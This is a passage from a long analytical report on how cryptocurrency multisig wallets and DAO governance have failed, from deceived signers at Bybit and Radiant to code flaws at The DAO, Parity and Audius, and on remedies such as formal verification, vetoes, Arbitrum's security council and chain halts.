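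Giving the signers different tools reduces the risk, but it matters how the signers are divided among the tools. The next table assumes that attackers have an independent 2 per cent chance of compromising each tool, in addition to the 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, and that they can combine signatures obtained in either way.

| Tools the five signers use | Theft risk, 3-of-5 | Theft risk, 4-of-5 |
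|---|---|---|
| One tool for all five | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Two tools, for three signers and two signers | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| Three tools, for two, two and one | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| A different tool for each signer | 0.3% | 0.01% |

A 3-of-5 wallet is slightly less safe with two tools than with one. Attackers can still get three signatures by compromising the tool that three signers share, and the second tool gives them another way to get some of the signatures they need. Adding a tool helps only when no single tool serves enough signers to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold then becomes useful again. With three tools, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 cuts the risk to a tenth, whereas with one tool it hardly changed the risk.

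The same check works for custody. At Ronin, Sky Mavis needed one more signature to meet the threshold, and it had permission to provide that signature on another organisation's behalf. A designer who counted the keys each organisation could use, including those it could use for others, would have found that one company could meet the threshold.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct protection against a false display is a second, independent display. Rivas and colleagues recommend hardware wallets that show a transaction's contents on their own screens, which can help even when attackers fully control the signer's laptop. These devices generally rely on EIP-712, a standard for signing messages with named fields such as "recipient" and "amount", so the signer doesn't have to approve an unreadable hash. But a Safe transaction often contains an instruction to another contract, packed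 into one field as a string of digits. EIP-712 doesn't specify how to decode that string, so the signer can read the field's label but not what the instruction will do.

Signers can also simulate a transaction before approving it, by running it on a copy of the ledger to see its effects. Radiant's signers did this, but Radiant says in SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers* that its checks and simulations showed nothing wrong. A simulation is informative only if it uses the data that the hardware wallet is about to sign. If malicious software gives the simulator a harmless version, the simulation will correctly show the effects of the wrong transaction. Comparing hashes, as OpenZeppelin recommends, has the same weakness if the signer does it on the infected machine.

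Transactions would be easier to read if wallets could do fewer things. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's cold wallet needed only to send ether and other tokens. A contract limited to those payments could have presented each one in plain terms, and it would have had no delegatecall for the attackers to use. This restriction suits a wallet that only stores and sends funds, but it would have been harder to apply at Drift, whose council had to be able to change prices, limits and administrators. The council's signing devices could still have displayed each of those changes in words.

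Another option is a service that automatically checks transactions against a fixed policy, such as allowing the cold wallet to pay only the hot wallet. Rivas and colleagues think that such a service might have stopped the theft at Bybit. However, the attackers submitted the final transaction themselves, as anyone can with a Safe, so a check on Bybit's own outgoing transactions would have missed it. To block such a transaction, the service would have to hold one of the required keys, or the wallet would need a guard that enforced the policy. Either could also stop legitimate payments if it failed.

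Suppliers can fix some weaknesses for all their customers at once. Since the theft, Safe's server has rejected any proposed transaction whose details don't match the attached signature. At Bybit, the first signature didn't match the details the next signer saw, so this check would have exposed the substitution. But attackers who control the whole website could still show a signer false details. Another safeguard, pinning, makes a browser refuse code that differs from a known version. Rivas and colleagues think pinning would have prevented the attack if the attackers could alter only the site's script files, but not if they could also alter the pages that loaded them.

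In response to Drift's losses, BlockSec recommended approvals that expire or that signers can revoke, and higher thresholds for transactions signed in advance. If approvals had expired after ten minutes, the attackers would have had to deceive two council members at almost the same time. But the groups that most need expiry would find that limit inconvenient, because signers who keep their keys offline in different time zones can't easily act that quickly. A limit of a day or two would be more practical but would give attackers more time. It also wouldn't have protected Bybit, whose signers approved the false transaction on the day the attackers used it.

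BlockSec also recommends an execution delay for powerful actions such as a change of administrator. Drift's council could then have seen the takeover on the ledger and blocked it before the attackers had any control. A delay works only if someone is watching and has the power to cancel. A two-day delay wouldn't have prevented the Ronin theft, because nobody noticed the missing money for six days. The delay also has to cover approvals that look routine, because the signers at Radiant and Bybit thought they were approving routine transactions. During a delay, an independent observer with an uncompromised computer could have read the pending transaction on the ledger and seen what it would do.

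These attacks take weeks, so observers may be able to notice something even earlier. Five weeks passed between the message to Radiant's engineers and the theft, 17 days between the takeover of the Safe developer's laptop and the theft from Bybit, and three weeks between the first preparations against Drift and the takeover. At Drift, some of the evidence was on the public ledger throughout, and council members could have asked why accounts linked to them held durable nonces.

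Using separate suppliers addresses the shared weakness most directly, but Radiant's experience raises doubts about how well it works. OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* quotes a developer known as banteg as saying that, to his knowledge, the compromised signers used different combinations of operating system, software and hardware wallet. If he was right, the attackers defeated several set-ups at once, and the table is too optimistic in treating the risks as independent. But ThreatCluster describes the malicious program as a macOS application, so the three victims' computers may have had more in common than he thought. The victims also all used Safe's interface and worked with the same people, and the attackers could approach them with the same story.

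Trail of Bits recommends that companies keep signing equipment physically separate from everyday work and on its own network, use independent transaction checks, and rehearse attacks. Separate equipment would have made it harder for a PDF on an engineer's work computer to affect Radiant's signing. At Bybit, however, it would have protected the signers only if they had also stopped relying on Safe's website to show them what they were approving. Trail of Bits quotes a more pessimistic security researcher, Tay, who believes that once these attackers are on someone's device, keeping the keys offline only slows them down.

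### How often do multisigs fail?

Statistics on cryptocurrency theft often include a category for losses from "key compromise", and its size depends on whether the analyst counts every unauthorised signature or only stolen keys. The seven thefts in the table of cases and the one at WazirX total about $2.9 billion, taking the lower figure for Multichain, and the broader definition would include all of it. The narrower definition would exclude the roughly 70 per cent that came from Bybit, WazirX, Radiant and Drift, where the attackers got signatures by deceiving people. The rest came from Ronin, Harmony, Multichain and Chainflip, where the attackers seem to have gained control of the keys themselves.

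Annual shares are also volatile, because a single theft can dominate a year's total. Bybit alone accounts for about half of the $2.9 billion. In June 2022, the analytics company Chainalysis estimated that thieves had taken more than $1 billion from bridges, and Ronin's $620 million could have been as much as three-fifths of that. A jump in the share of losses from compromised keys may therefore reflect one theft and be weak evidence about the security of the average wallet.

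Trail of Bits argues that attackers have shifted over time from exploiting faulty code to exploiting people and procedures because companies have become better at securing their code. Two weeks before the Bybit theft, one of its engineers, Josselin Feist, predicted that any billion-dollar theft in 2025 would come from a failure of operational security and not from a smart contract. He was right about Bybit, the largest case. However, Trail of Bits sells security advice, and the three thefts it cites show that attackers have become good at deceiving signers, but not that faulty code has become less of a problem.

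The bigger gap is the lack of data on wallets that never failed. None of these reports gives the number of multisigs that guarded comparable sums, how long they did so or what thresholds they used. Eight thefts in under five years would be a failure rate of 8 per cent if there were 100 such wallets, but 0.08 per cent if there were 10,000. The cases also don't show which thresholds are safest. Attackers beat several wallets that required two or three signatures, but if most large wallets have such thresholds, we would expect this even if the threshold made no difference.

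Failed attacks are even harder to count. Companies have little reason to announce that someone nearly deceived their staff, and when a signer notices a strange address and refuses to sign, the ledger does not record the refusal.

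## What happens when the enforcing code is wrong?

At Radiant and Bybit, the wallets checked the signatures correctly, but the signers had approved the wrong transactions. In other cases the program itself is faulty and may pay out money without anyone's approval or lock out the people entitled to use it. A voting contract may also work correctly but carry out mistaken instructions, or voters may see something different from what the contract records or runs.

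### Payments that nobody approved

The DAO was an investment fund that raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). A member could leave by using a "split" function, which moved their share of the ether into a separate "child DAO". The function paid the member before reducing their recorded balance, as CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* explains.

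The order mattered because a payment on Ethereum can trigger a program at the receiving end, which runs before the payer's program continues. Suppose the contract owes an attacker 100 ether. When it sends the money, the attacker's program immediately requests another withdrawal. The record still shows 100 ether, so the contract pays again. After 30 rounds the attacker has 3,000 ether, and the contract finally sets the balance to zero. If it had set the balance to zero before paying, the second request would have produced nothing.

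Buterin (2016) described this method in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* on 17 June, while the attacker was still using it. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it's the good guys* (2026) puts the loss at about $60 million, somewhat more than Feichtinger and colleagues do.

CIO reports that the flaw had been public for more than a week before the attack and was known to affect several Ethereum contracts. Slock.it, which developed the framework behind The DAO, said on 12 June that it had patched its own code. It urged The DAO to adopt the new version but also said that other factors kept the existing funds safe. The attack began five days later. The stolen ether had to stay in a child DAO for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to agree on the fork that undid the theft.

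In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the repeated payment a "feature" and said the ether was "rightfully claimed". BonkDAO's buyer could make a better case, because most of the votes cast there supported the transfer, while The DAO's members had not voted on the withdrawals.

Audius, a music-streaming service, lost money in July 2022 because anyone could set up its governance contract a second time. A contract's setup function records who has authority and how voting works. Developers normally run it once, and the contract then stores a marker that blocks further attempts. Audius (2022) traces the failure to where its contracts stored this marker.

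Audius had made its contracts upgradeable, so each consisted of two programs that shared one set of numbered storage slots. One program kept the administrator's address in slot 0. The second program used slot 0 for two yes-or-no markers, "setup is finished" and "setup is under way", so it read parts of the address as the markers. Because those parts weren't zero, it read both markers as "yes". The second program allowed calls to the setup function whenever setup was marked as under way, so the function could now be called at any time.

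On 23 July, an attacker ran the setup again, rewrote the voting rules and recorded a delegation of 10 trillion AUDIO tokens to themselves. The tokens didn't exist, but the contract counted them as votes. The attacker's first proposal failed because it received no votes. The second passed 17 minutes after the first attempt and moved 18.6 million AUDIO out of the community treasury. MusicTech's *Audius was hacked over the weekend for $6m in AUDIO tokens* values the tokens at $6.1 million and reports that they sold for only $1.07 million. Audius had voting procedures, time delays and a community override to prevent such a transfer, but anyone who could repeat the setup could also change those safeguards.

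The team regained control about three hours after the attack began by using the same flaw to replace its contracts with versions that blocked every action. This also froze the AUDIO token for six and a half hours. If the attacker had installed a blocking contract first, the team might have been locked out permanently.

### Wallets that lock out their owners

The software company Parity offered an Ethereum multisig that failed twice in 2017. To save fees, Parity kept most of the wallet's logic in one shared contract, called a library. Each customer's wallet held its own money and list of owners, and used delegatecall to run the library's code on its own data.

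*An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017), published on the computer-security research blog Hacking Distributed, explains the first failure. A wallet forwarded any instruction it didn't recognise to the library, which included the setup function that names a wallet's owners. In July, an attacker sent setup instructions to three wallets, became their owner and took 153,037 ether, worth more than $30 million. The attacker paid 60 cents in fees to take about $6.1 million from one of the wallets. The number of owner signatures required made no difference, because the attacker had replaced the owners.

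Volunteers then emptied the remaining vulnerable wallets before other thieves could. They secured more than 377,000 ether and $78 million in other tokens, and promised the owners new wallets with the same settings. But according to Hacking Distributed, there was little hope of recovering what the attacker had taken. The Parity thief could spend the stolen ether at once, whereas The DAO's rules had held the ether stolen from it for 34 days.

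Parity released a repaired library the next day. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* explains that the new setup function ran only if the data it was working on listed no owners. This protected the customers' wallets, which all had owners. But the library was also a contract with its own data, which listed no owners because nobody had set the library up.

On 6 November, a user called devops199 ran setup on the library, became its owner and destroyed it with a function meant for retiring old wallets. Every wallet that depended on the library was left forwarding its instructions to an address that no longer held any code. Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017) quotes Parity's count of 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, worth about $170 million at the following week's price. The owners still had their keys, but no number of signatures could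 move the money. Parity proposed changes to Ethereum that would have let the creator of a destroyed contract put new code at its address (Hacking Distributed, 2017). Ethereum's users never adopted them.

The user described the destruction as an accident, but Kosta Popov, whose company had about $1 million in a frozen wallet, called it deliberate. Either way, Parity could have prevented it. A GitHub contributor had pointed out the problem in early August. According to *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, by the law firm Proskauer, the contributor recommended that Parity run the setup function on the library itself. Parity considered this a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update.

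Parity explained that it had derived the library from an audited wallet with as few changes as possible. The library therefore kept the wallet's setup function and a way to retire the contract. A wallet needs the first and perhaps the second, but both were unnecessary and dangerous in a library shared by hundreds of wallets.

The owners could have recovered if their wallets had been able to switch to another library, and OpenZeppelin recommended an upgrade mechanism that would allow this. But attackers can also exploit an upgrade mechanism. Bybit's attackers took over its Safe by changing the stored address of the program it ran. At Audius, the flaw came from how the team had made its contracts upgradeable, though the same arrangement later let the team repair them.

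### Approved instructions that contain a mistake

Members can also approve an action that doesn't do what they hoped, as happened with Compound's failed oracle upgrade. The repair had to wait at least a week, like any other change. If such an error costs users $1 million a day, a week's wait costs them $7 million, even if everyone agrees on the repair immediately.

But a quick repair can be worse than the original fault. Parity's new library came out a day after the theft, and the flaw in it froze far more money than the thief had taken. A compulsory two-day delay probably wouldn't have helped, since the warning on GitHub came about two weeks after the release. Parity needed a longer delay and someone who would recognise the warning as urgent.

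Code can reject some mistakes. If five signers want to raise their threshold to 4 and enter 44, Safe rejects the change because the threshold can't exceed the number of signers. A wrong address is harder to catch. Any number of the right length is a possible Ethereum address, so a contract can't distinguish the auditor's account from one whose key nobody has. The members could first send a small sum and ask the auditor to confirm its arrival, but in a DAO that may require two votes.

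### Voters who saw something different

Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency payments come from, lost control of its DAO in May 2023. Its members voted on proposals whose instructions were in a separate program, stored at its own address. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that an attacker bought governance tokens and submitted a proposal that closely imitated one the members had already accepted. Unlike the earlier program, the new one could destroy itself. After the members approved it, the attacker destroyed it and put malicious code at the same address, which let the attacker withdraw governance tokens that belonged to others.

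A hash of the proposal, like the one in OpenZeppelin's voting contract, would not have prevented this, because it would have covered the instruction "run the program at this address", which never changed, but not the program itself. A voting contract could detect a change to the program by recording its hash when the vote begins and checking it again just before execution. Members would still have to check whether the program relied on any other code that somebody could replace.

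Voters at Beanstalk and Term Labs could have found the theft by reading the instructions. At Tornado Cash, a careful reader could have found only the self-destruct feature, because the attacker had not yet installed the malicious code. Members could have spotted that feature by comparing the proposal line by line with the earlier one, but they seem to have trusted that the two were alike.

From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a bug in Tally, a widely used website for voting in DAOs, caused votes against proposals to be recorded as votes in favour. No attacker was involved. The site prepared the wrong transaction, and voters signed it. Few of them could have read the details of what they were signing, and nobody noticed the bug for almost four months. Even a voter who had noticed could not have corrected the vote, because votes on the blockchain were final.

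Each reversed vote changes the margin by twice its size. Suppose the true result is 100 votes for and 110 against, and opponents with 6 of the 110 votes use the faulty site. The ledger shows 106 for and 104 against, and the proposal passes. In a DAO that counts only votes in favour towards its quorum, the bug would also help a proposal reach quorum. Feichtinger and colleagues know of no evidence that the bug significantly influenced any result. They point out that Tally's code was not public, so outsiders couldn't have found the error by reading the code. Voters could have found the error by looking up their own votes on the ledger.

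### What audits and tests miss

OpenZeppelin audited Audius's contracts in August 2020, before their launch. A second firm, Kudelski, reviewed later changes in October 2021, but these didn't include the faulty part. The flaw had been live for 21 months when the attacker used it. Audius had introduced it by modifying a standard OpenZeppelin design, and OpenZeppelin confirmed that its own version was safe.

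Reusing audited code, which developers usually consider good practice, doesn't guarantee that the combined system is safe. Feichtinger and colleagues found that mixing code from different sources had caused at least two hacks, and the failures at Parity and Audius also arose from the way parts fitted together.

Ordinary tests can miss such faults too. Hacking Distributed points out that the setup function behind Parity's first failure behaved correctly. The mistake was letting outsiders call it, so to catch it the developers would have had to test who could call each function as well as what it did. Hacking Distributed's *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017) describes a similar flaw that its author had found and fixed the year before in a multisig wallet from another company, BitGo.

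Long use doesn't prove that code is safe. In 2026, according to Protos, friendly hackers rescued more than 50 ether, worth over $100,000, from an old contract of The DAO. The flaw they used had gone unnoticed for ten years, even though the code was some of the best known on Ethereum.

These cases make audits look worse than they are, because a fault that an auditor catches seldom makes the news. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two vote-counting errors, at MakerDAO and Keep3r Network, that were discovered before anyone exploited them. Keep3r's contract let people vote again on the same proposal without properly subtracting their first vote, so an attacker could have won with very few tokens.

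Less code is also easier to audit. ConsenSys' *SimpleMultisigWallet Audit* (2018) praised one multisig because its simplicity left very little for an attacker to exploit. Hacking Distributed likewise blames complexity for the Parity theft and says the developers would probably have noticed the mistake if the wallet had been a single contract.

### What a formal proof covers

An audit depends on what the reviewers think to look for. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program should do, and uses software called a prover to show that the program meets it. A successful proof covers every input that the specification describes, including those nobody would think to test.

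For the Tezos multisig, Bernardo and colleagues specified exactly when a call that asks the wallet to act should succeed. The caller must attach no money and supply the current counter value. The list of signatures must have one slot per key, though slots may be empty. Every signature supplied must be valid, and there must be enough of them to reach the threshold. The contract then raises the counter by one and either carries out the approved operations or installs the new keys and threshold. The proof shows that the contract meets this specification for any number of keys.

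That is a strong result about a single call, but Bernardo and colleagues say their method could not cover interactions between contracts or a contract's whole lifetime. The table shows what a proof would have needed to cover to rule out the failures described above.

| Failure | Property that should have held | What the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Nobody withdraws more than their share | A recipient's program that calls back during a payment |
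| Parity theft | Only the owners can name new owners | The wallet and the library together |
| Parity freeze | No outsider can disable a wallet | The library's own data and the wallets' dependence on it |
| Audius | Setup happens only once | Two programs that share storage, over many calls |
| Tornado Cash | The program that runs is the one members approved | The period between the vote and execution |
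| Tally | The ledger records the vote that the voter chose | A website outside the blockchain |

A proof about one call to one contract would probably have missed all six, but some methods cover more. Bernardo and colleagues cite researchers who modelled the interactions and lifetimes of contracts in Scilla, the language of the Zilliqa blockchain, and proved safety properties of a crowdfunding contract. To rule out the reuse of signatures on Tezos, Bernardo and colleagues planned to use specialised tools that model what an attacker can do.

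The proof is about a mathematical model of the software that runs Tezos contracts. In 2019, the model shared no code with the software Tezos operators used, so the two could have behaved differently. The proof also assumes that basic operations such as signature checks work.

*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (Bugrara, 2019) describes verifying the compiled program, which is what the network runs. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates a developer's code into that form, but the work is slow. Bugrara first proved that a tiny program always returned the number 5, then added features one at a time until the program became SimpleMultiSig, a real Ethereum multisig. Even then, the specification covered only some of the properties the wallet should have.

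The proofs also came with small exceptions. Bugrara couldn't quickly work out how much data a transaction could carry before the contract ran out of memory, so the specification assumed a limit of about 65,000 bytes, and the proof doesn't apply to longer transactions. An earlier verification of Gnosis Safe, as Safe was then called, had used the same shortcut. The exception may never matter in practice, but someone told only that a wallet is "formally verified" wouldn't know about it. Bugrara adds that a prover can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and an error in that code could make it accept a faulty program.

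### When the specification is wrong

A prover can only check whether a program meets its specification. Somebody has to translate the members' wishes into that specification as mathematical statements, and Bugrara stresses that the proof assumes this translation is right.

A reasonable specification can omit the requirement that would have ruled out an attack. A developer of The DAO might have required that a member's recorded balance be zero at the end of a withdrawal. The code would have met this requirement even during the attack, because it set the balance to zero after the last of the repeated payments. The developer would also have needed to require that the total paid to a member never exceed their share, which someone who hadn't thought of repeated withdrawals could easily have left out.

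Bernardo and colleagues describe the threshold as a number between 1 and the number of owners, but their Tezos specification sets no such limit when the owners change the threshold. If five owners approved a threshold of 44 by mistake, the contract would accept it and lock them out. A threshold of 0 would let anyone use the wallet without a signature. The proof remains valid in both cases because the contract does what the specification requires.

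Bugrara proposes testing a specification by putting errors into the program. Suppose someone removes the line that compares the number of signatures with the threshold. If the prover still accepts the program, the specification omits that requirement. This test finds an omission only if someone thinks to introduce the corresponding error. Bugrara also argues that a specification should be easier to read than the program. Otherwise, people who can't judge the program can't judge the specification either.

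A contract can also check a broad rule while it is running. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a proposal to hold outgoing payments for, say, 24 hours and reverse them automatically if they break a stated rule, such as a cap on total withdrawals. At The DAO, a cap might have limited the loss even if nobody had foreseen the attack method. But these rules are also hard to get right, and a cap low enough to stop a thief could block members who all want to leave at once.

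Some of what members want is hard to put into any specification. Members who vote to pay an auditor presumably expect a competent audit, but the contract can confirm only that the approved sum went to the approved address.

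## Who can stop or reverse a decision the code has accepted?

Once a contract has accepted a vote or a set of signatures, it will carry out the decision unless someone intervenes, which is possible in most systems. The table lists five ways to intervene, from mildest to strongest.

| Intervention | Who decides | Threshold | Speed | Power it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution delay | Each user, alone | None | Automatic | Time to leave or raise the alarm |
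| Veto | Usually a multisig | Set by that multisig | Any time before execution | Blocking any decision |
| Security council | A small multisig | 9 of 12 at Arbitrum | Hours to days | Replacing core contracts |
| Halt | The network's operators | Just over a third of voting power on Cosmos Hub | Hours | Stopping everyone's transactions |
| Fork | Operators, and the users who follow them | None fixed | About a month for Ethereum in 2016 | Rewriting any balance |

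### Time to object

An execution delay gives users time to withdraw their money and observers time to notice a problem, but it doesn't cancel the decision. It concentrates no power because nobody has to decide anything. In August 2026, the exchange Binance reported that its monitoring had detected a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. Binance says it helped to neutralise the threat. If the proposal could have taken effect a few days earlier, the warning would have come too late.

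The right to leave helps some people more than others. Depositors in a lending protocol can withdraw their deposits, but holders of governance tokens can leave only by selling them to someone who doesn't know about the decision or doesn't object to it. The funds in the treasury remain subject to the decision.

A DAO can also make the delay depend on the amount of opposition. Under dual governance, users who have deposited money with a protocol can lock up their deposits in protest, even if they hold no governance tokens. The more they lock up, the longer the decision is delayed, which gives them time to withdraw before it takes effect. This would suit a case like Term Labs, where depositors owned the money but had hardly any active votes, though only if they noticed the proposal in time. It also lets large depositors delay changes that everyone else needs, including urgent repairs.

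### Vetoes

A veto authority can cancel a decision but can't make one. DAOs may need to cancel a decision for ordinary reasons as well as in emergencies, since markets may move or someone may find a bug between the vote and its execution. Pahari and colleagues report that Aave, a lending protocol, had cancelled nine proposals after they passed.

Pahari and colleagues' evidence that vetoes stop attacks comes from their review of Feichtinger and colleagues' 28 incidents. They class 16 of these as governance attacks. In six, the attackers exploited bugs in the governance contract, and in the other ten they acquired tokens. The remaining 12 incidents had causes such as a badly designed protocol, members who hadn't checked a proposal properly, or bribery, which Pahari and colleagues think no voting rules can eliminate.

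In all five of the token attacks that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal. Among the five that succeeded, Pahari and colleagues mention a veto holder only at Yuan Finance. If the other four DAOs had none, attacks failed at five of the six DAOs with a veto holder and at none of the four without one. If having a veto holder made no difference, all five failures would fall among those six DAOs in only 6 of the 252 possible arrangements, or about 2.4 per cent of the time.

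That is suggestive, but there are only ten cases, and they are the ones researchers happened to hear about. A party that could refuse may not have done so, and the voters may have defeated some of the five proposals on their own. On the other hand, the count leaves out attacks that a veto deterred. Pahari and colleagues think a veto holder at Compound would have discouraged the 2024 attackers from submitting their proposal.

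Yuan's veto holder could have cancelled the malicious proposal but didn't. Pahari and colleagues conclude that veto holders must follow every open vote and recognise a malicious proposal before it takes effect. This work is tedious, and an attacker can make it more so by submitting meaningless proposals first, as happened at Synthetify.

At Venus, the veto holder vetoed the proposal that had offered its supporters a payment. The veto saved the treasury but overruled most of the votes cast. Few people would defend a majority won by offering payment, but the code also lets a veto holder overrule an honest majority. A veto that covers every proposal also covers a proposal to dismiss the veto holder, so the members can't take the power back by voting.

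The members of Indexed Finance had to improvise, and held off their second attacker by threatening to lock the treasury permanently. The threat was a poor substitute for a veto because it could only deter someone who wanted the money. An attacker who wanted to ruin the project would have been happy to see the treasury locked.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

A security council can act as well as block the actions of others. Arbitrum's has 12 members, any nine of whom can replace the network's core contracts without a vote or a delay. Its members serve in two cohorts, which a contract replaces in turn. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025), a review of changes to that contract, found the changes correctly implemented apart from two minor issues. One could have put the same nominee into a cohort twice and made the replacement fail.

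The council used its powers in April 2026, after attackers used deception to exploit a bridge belonging to Kelp DAO. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that is supposed to be backed by ether. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bridge relied on a single verifier. On 18 April, the attackers obtained 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million, and used them as collateral to borrow ether. About $71 million of the proceeds reached an address on Arbitrum.

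Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ether out of the attackers' address without the key, which only the attackers held. The council replaced the Inbox, an Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum, with a version that could send a transaction in another account's name. It used this version to transfer the ether to a holding address, then restored the original contract. All of this happened in one indivisible transaction, and other users noticed no interruption.

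The freeze must have taken place on 20 April, more than two days after the theft. The council's notice dates it to 11.26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours before that. The council seems to have spent much of the time before the freeze debating. Travers Smith quotes a council member on the "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political", and reports that law enforcement contributed.

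Releasing the money takes far longer. Only a vote of Arbitrum's DAO can move it from the holding address. In May, 90.96 per cent of votes supported giving it to a relief fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). That vote did not release the money. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* lists the remaining steps: a three-day wait before a binding vote, at least 14 days of voting, an eight-day wait, about a week for the result to reach Ethereum, and three more days on Ethereum. Together these take about 35 days at minimum.

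The council acted faster the second time. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. The money began to leave at 20:24 UTC on 29 October, by the times in The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). The council froze the part that had reached Arbitrum less than four hours later, at 00:08 on 30 October, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB*. Binance expected that recovering the frozen funds would take about 49 days, according to *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

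The council's share of the rescue was small. Binance said that partners, including the companies behind the two largest dollar tokens, had helped to freeze roughly $3 billion. The ether frozen on Arbitrum was worth about $18.5 million at the price The National gives. But the council also froze 74.56 million ARB, Arbitrum's own governance token. Constitutional proposals at Arbitrum need at least 150 million votes, so the thieves could have reached about half the quorum by delegating those tokens to themselves. By early December, the proposal to return the assets had 160.6 million votes in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

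The council also repairs code. Another *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 24 May, describes a fault in the Ethereum timelock that Arbitrum's decisions pass through. The bridge that delivers those decisions held the role that allowed it to submit them, and the timelock contained a function for giving up that role. If the bridge had given it up, approved decisions could presumably no longer have reached the timelock. The council fixed the fault less than three days after learning of it. Compound's members, who had no such body when their price oracle failed, needed at least a week.

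### One threshold for acting, another for refusing

The council needs approval from nine of its 12 members to act. An attacker would therefore need nine approvals to misuse its powers, but four members who are asleep, travelling or unwilling can prevent it from acting. If each member independently has a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable at a given moment, there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least four are unreachable at once.

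A threshold of three would almost remove that problem, because ten members would have to be out of reach, a chance of less than one in 200,000. Three members would be far too few to trust with replacing any contract, but they might be enough to cancel a pending decision, because a mistaken cancellation usually leaves things as they were and the members can vote again. A DAO could therefore set a low threshold for cancelling decisions and a high one for carrying them out. However, three obstinate or bribed members could then block every decision.

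Council members also become targets, as they did at Drift. Travers Smith reports that the attackers there posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors in person at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own to win trust. Arbitrum's higher threshold would have required them to deceive nine people instead of two, but they would also have had much more to gain.

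### Courts and the people who hold an override

Once someone can move money without its holder's key, a court can order or forbid them to do so. On 1 May 2026, before the DAO had voted on Kelp's ether, a US court order restricted the DAO from moving it. The creditors behind the order were victims of North Korean terrorism with large unpaid judgments against the country. They argued that the ether could go towards the debt because suspected North Korean hackers had briefly held it. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served the restraining notice on the DAO by posting it on the DAO's forum.

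So two groups of victims claimed the same money. The council could take the ether from the thieves, but neither it nor the code could settle who should get it. The Binance case raised the same problem. On 18 November, a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction that named the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties holding assets from the theft. Binance's proposal bars any transfer while a court order prevents it. Coin Insider reports that Binance also promised to cover, without limit, the legal costs and liabilities of the foundation, the company that develops Arbitrum and the council's members. Council members evidently face enough legal risk for that promise to matter.

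After thieves took $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022, some of the money ended up in vaults on a service called Oasis. The English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to recover the money through a known flaw in the code, which was the company's only way into the vaults. In another case, *Tulip Trading*, a claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers owed legal duties to people who had lost access to their coins. On Travers Smith's reading of the Court of Appeal's preliminary ruling, whether they do depends on how much control the developers have over the code.

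Designers of a system have a reason to leave out overrides, because nobody can usefully order a person to reverse a payment if that person has no way to do so. But victims of a theft then have nobody to ask for help.

### Stopping the whole network

When no one cancels a bad decision in time, the operators of a blockchain can stop producing blocks. Neutron, a small blockchain linked to the larger Cosmos Hub, was in maintenance mode by mid-2026. That September, an attacker spent about $20,200 on its governance tokens and passed a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". The proposal gave the attacker control of two applications whose contracts held a combined $9.5 million, according to White in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

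Neutron paused, which trapped about $5 million. Cosmos Hub's validators then stopped their network too, because the attacker had moved some of the money there. It stayed offline for just over 24 hours, according to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*. During the halt, the validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's own token, to a multisig run by companies that operate validators. Protos puts the amount at 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million, while White gives 1.73 million, citing a recovery update from the Hub's forum.

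The two halts saved four-fifths of the money, but the attacker still kept about $1.8 million, or $89 for every dollar spent on votes. The halts also stopped transactions for everyone on Cosmos Hub, including people who had never used Neutron. A veto before the proposal took effect would not have interrupted those people's transactions.

Cosmos Hub's validators have voting power in proportion to the tokens they and their backers have locked up. The network needs about two-thirds of that power to produce blocks, so validators with just over a third can stop it by switching off their machines. Validators halted the network on 30 November to repair a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. AltcoinLog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026) explains that they agreed on this privately because a vote would have taken time and alerted attackers.

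To hide the flaw a little longer, the developers released the repair only in compiled form, without source code. Validators could check that they had received the right file but couldn't read what it would do. For a while, they ran a public network on rules they had to take on trust, although a blockchain is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

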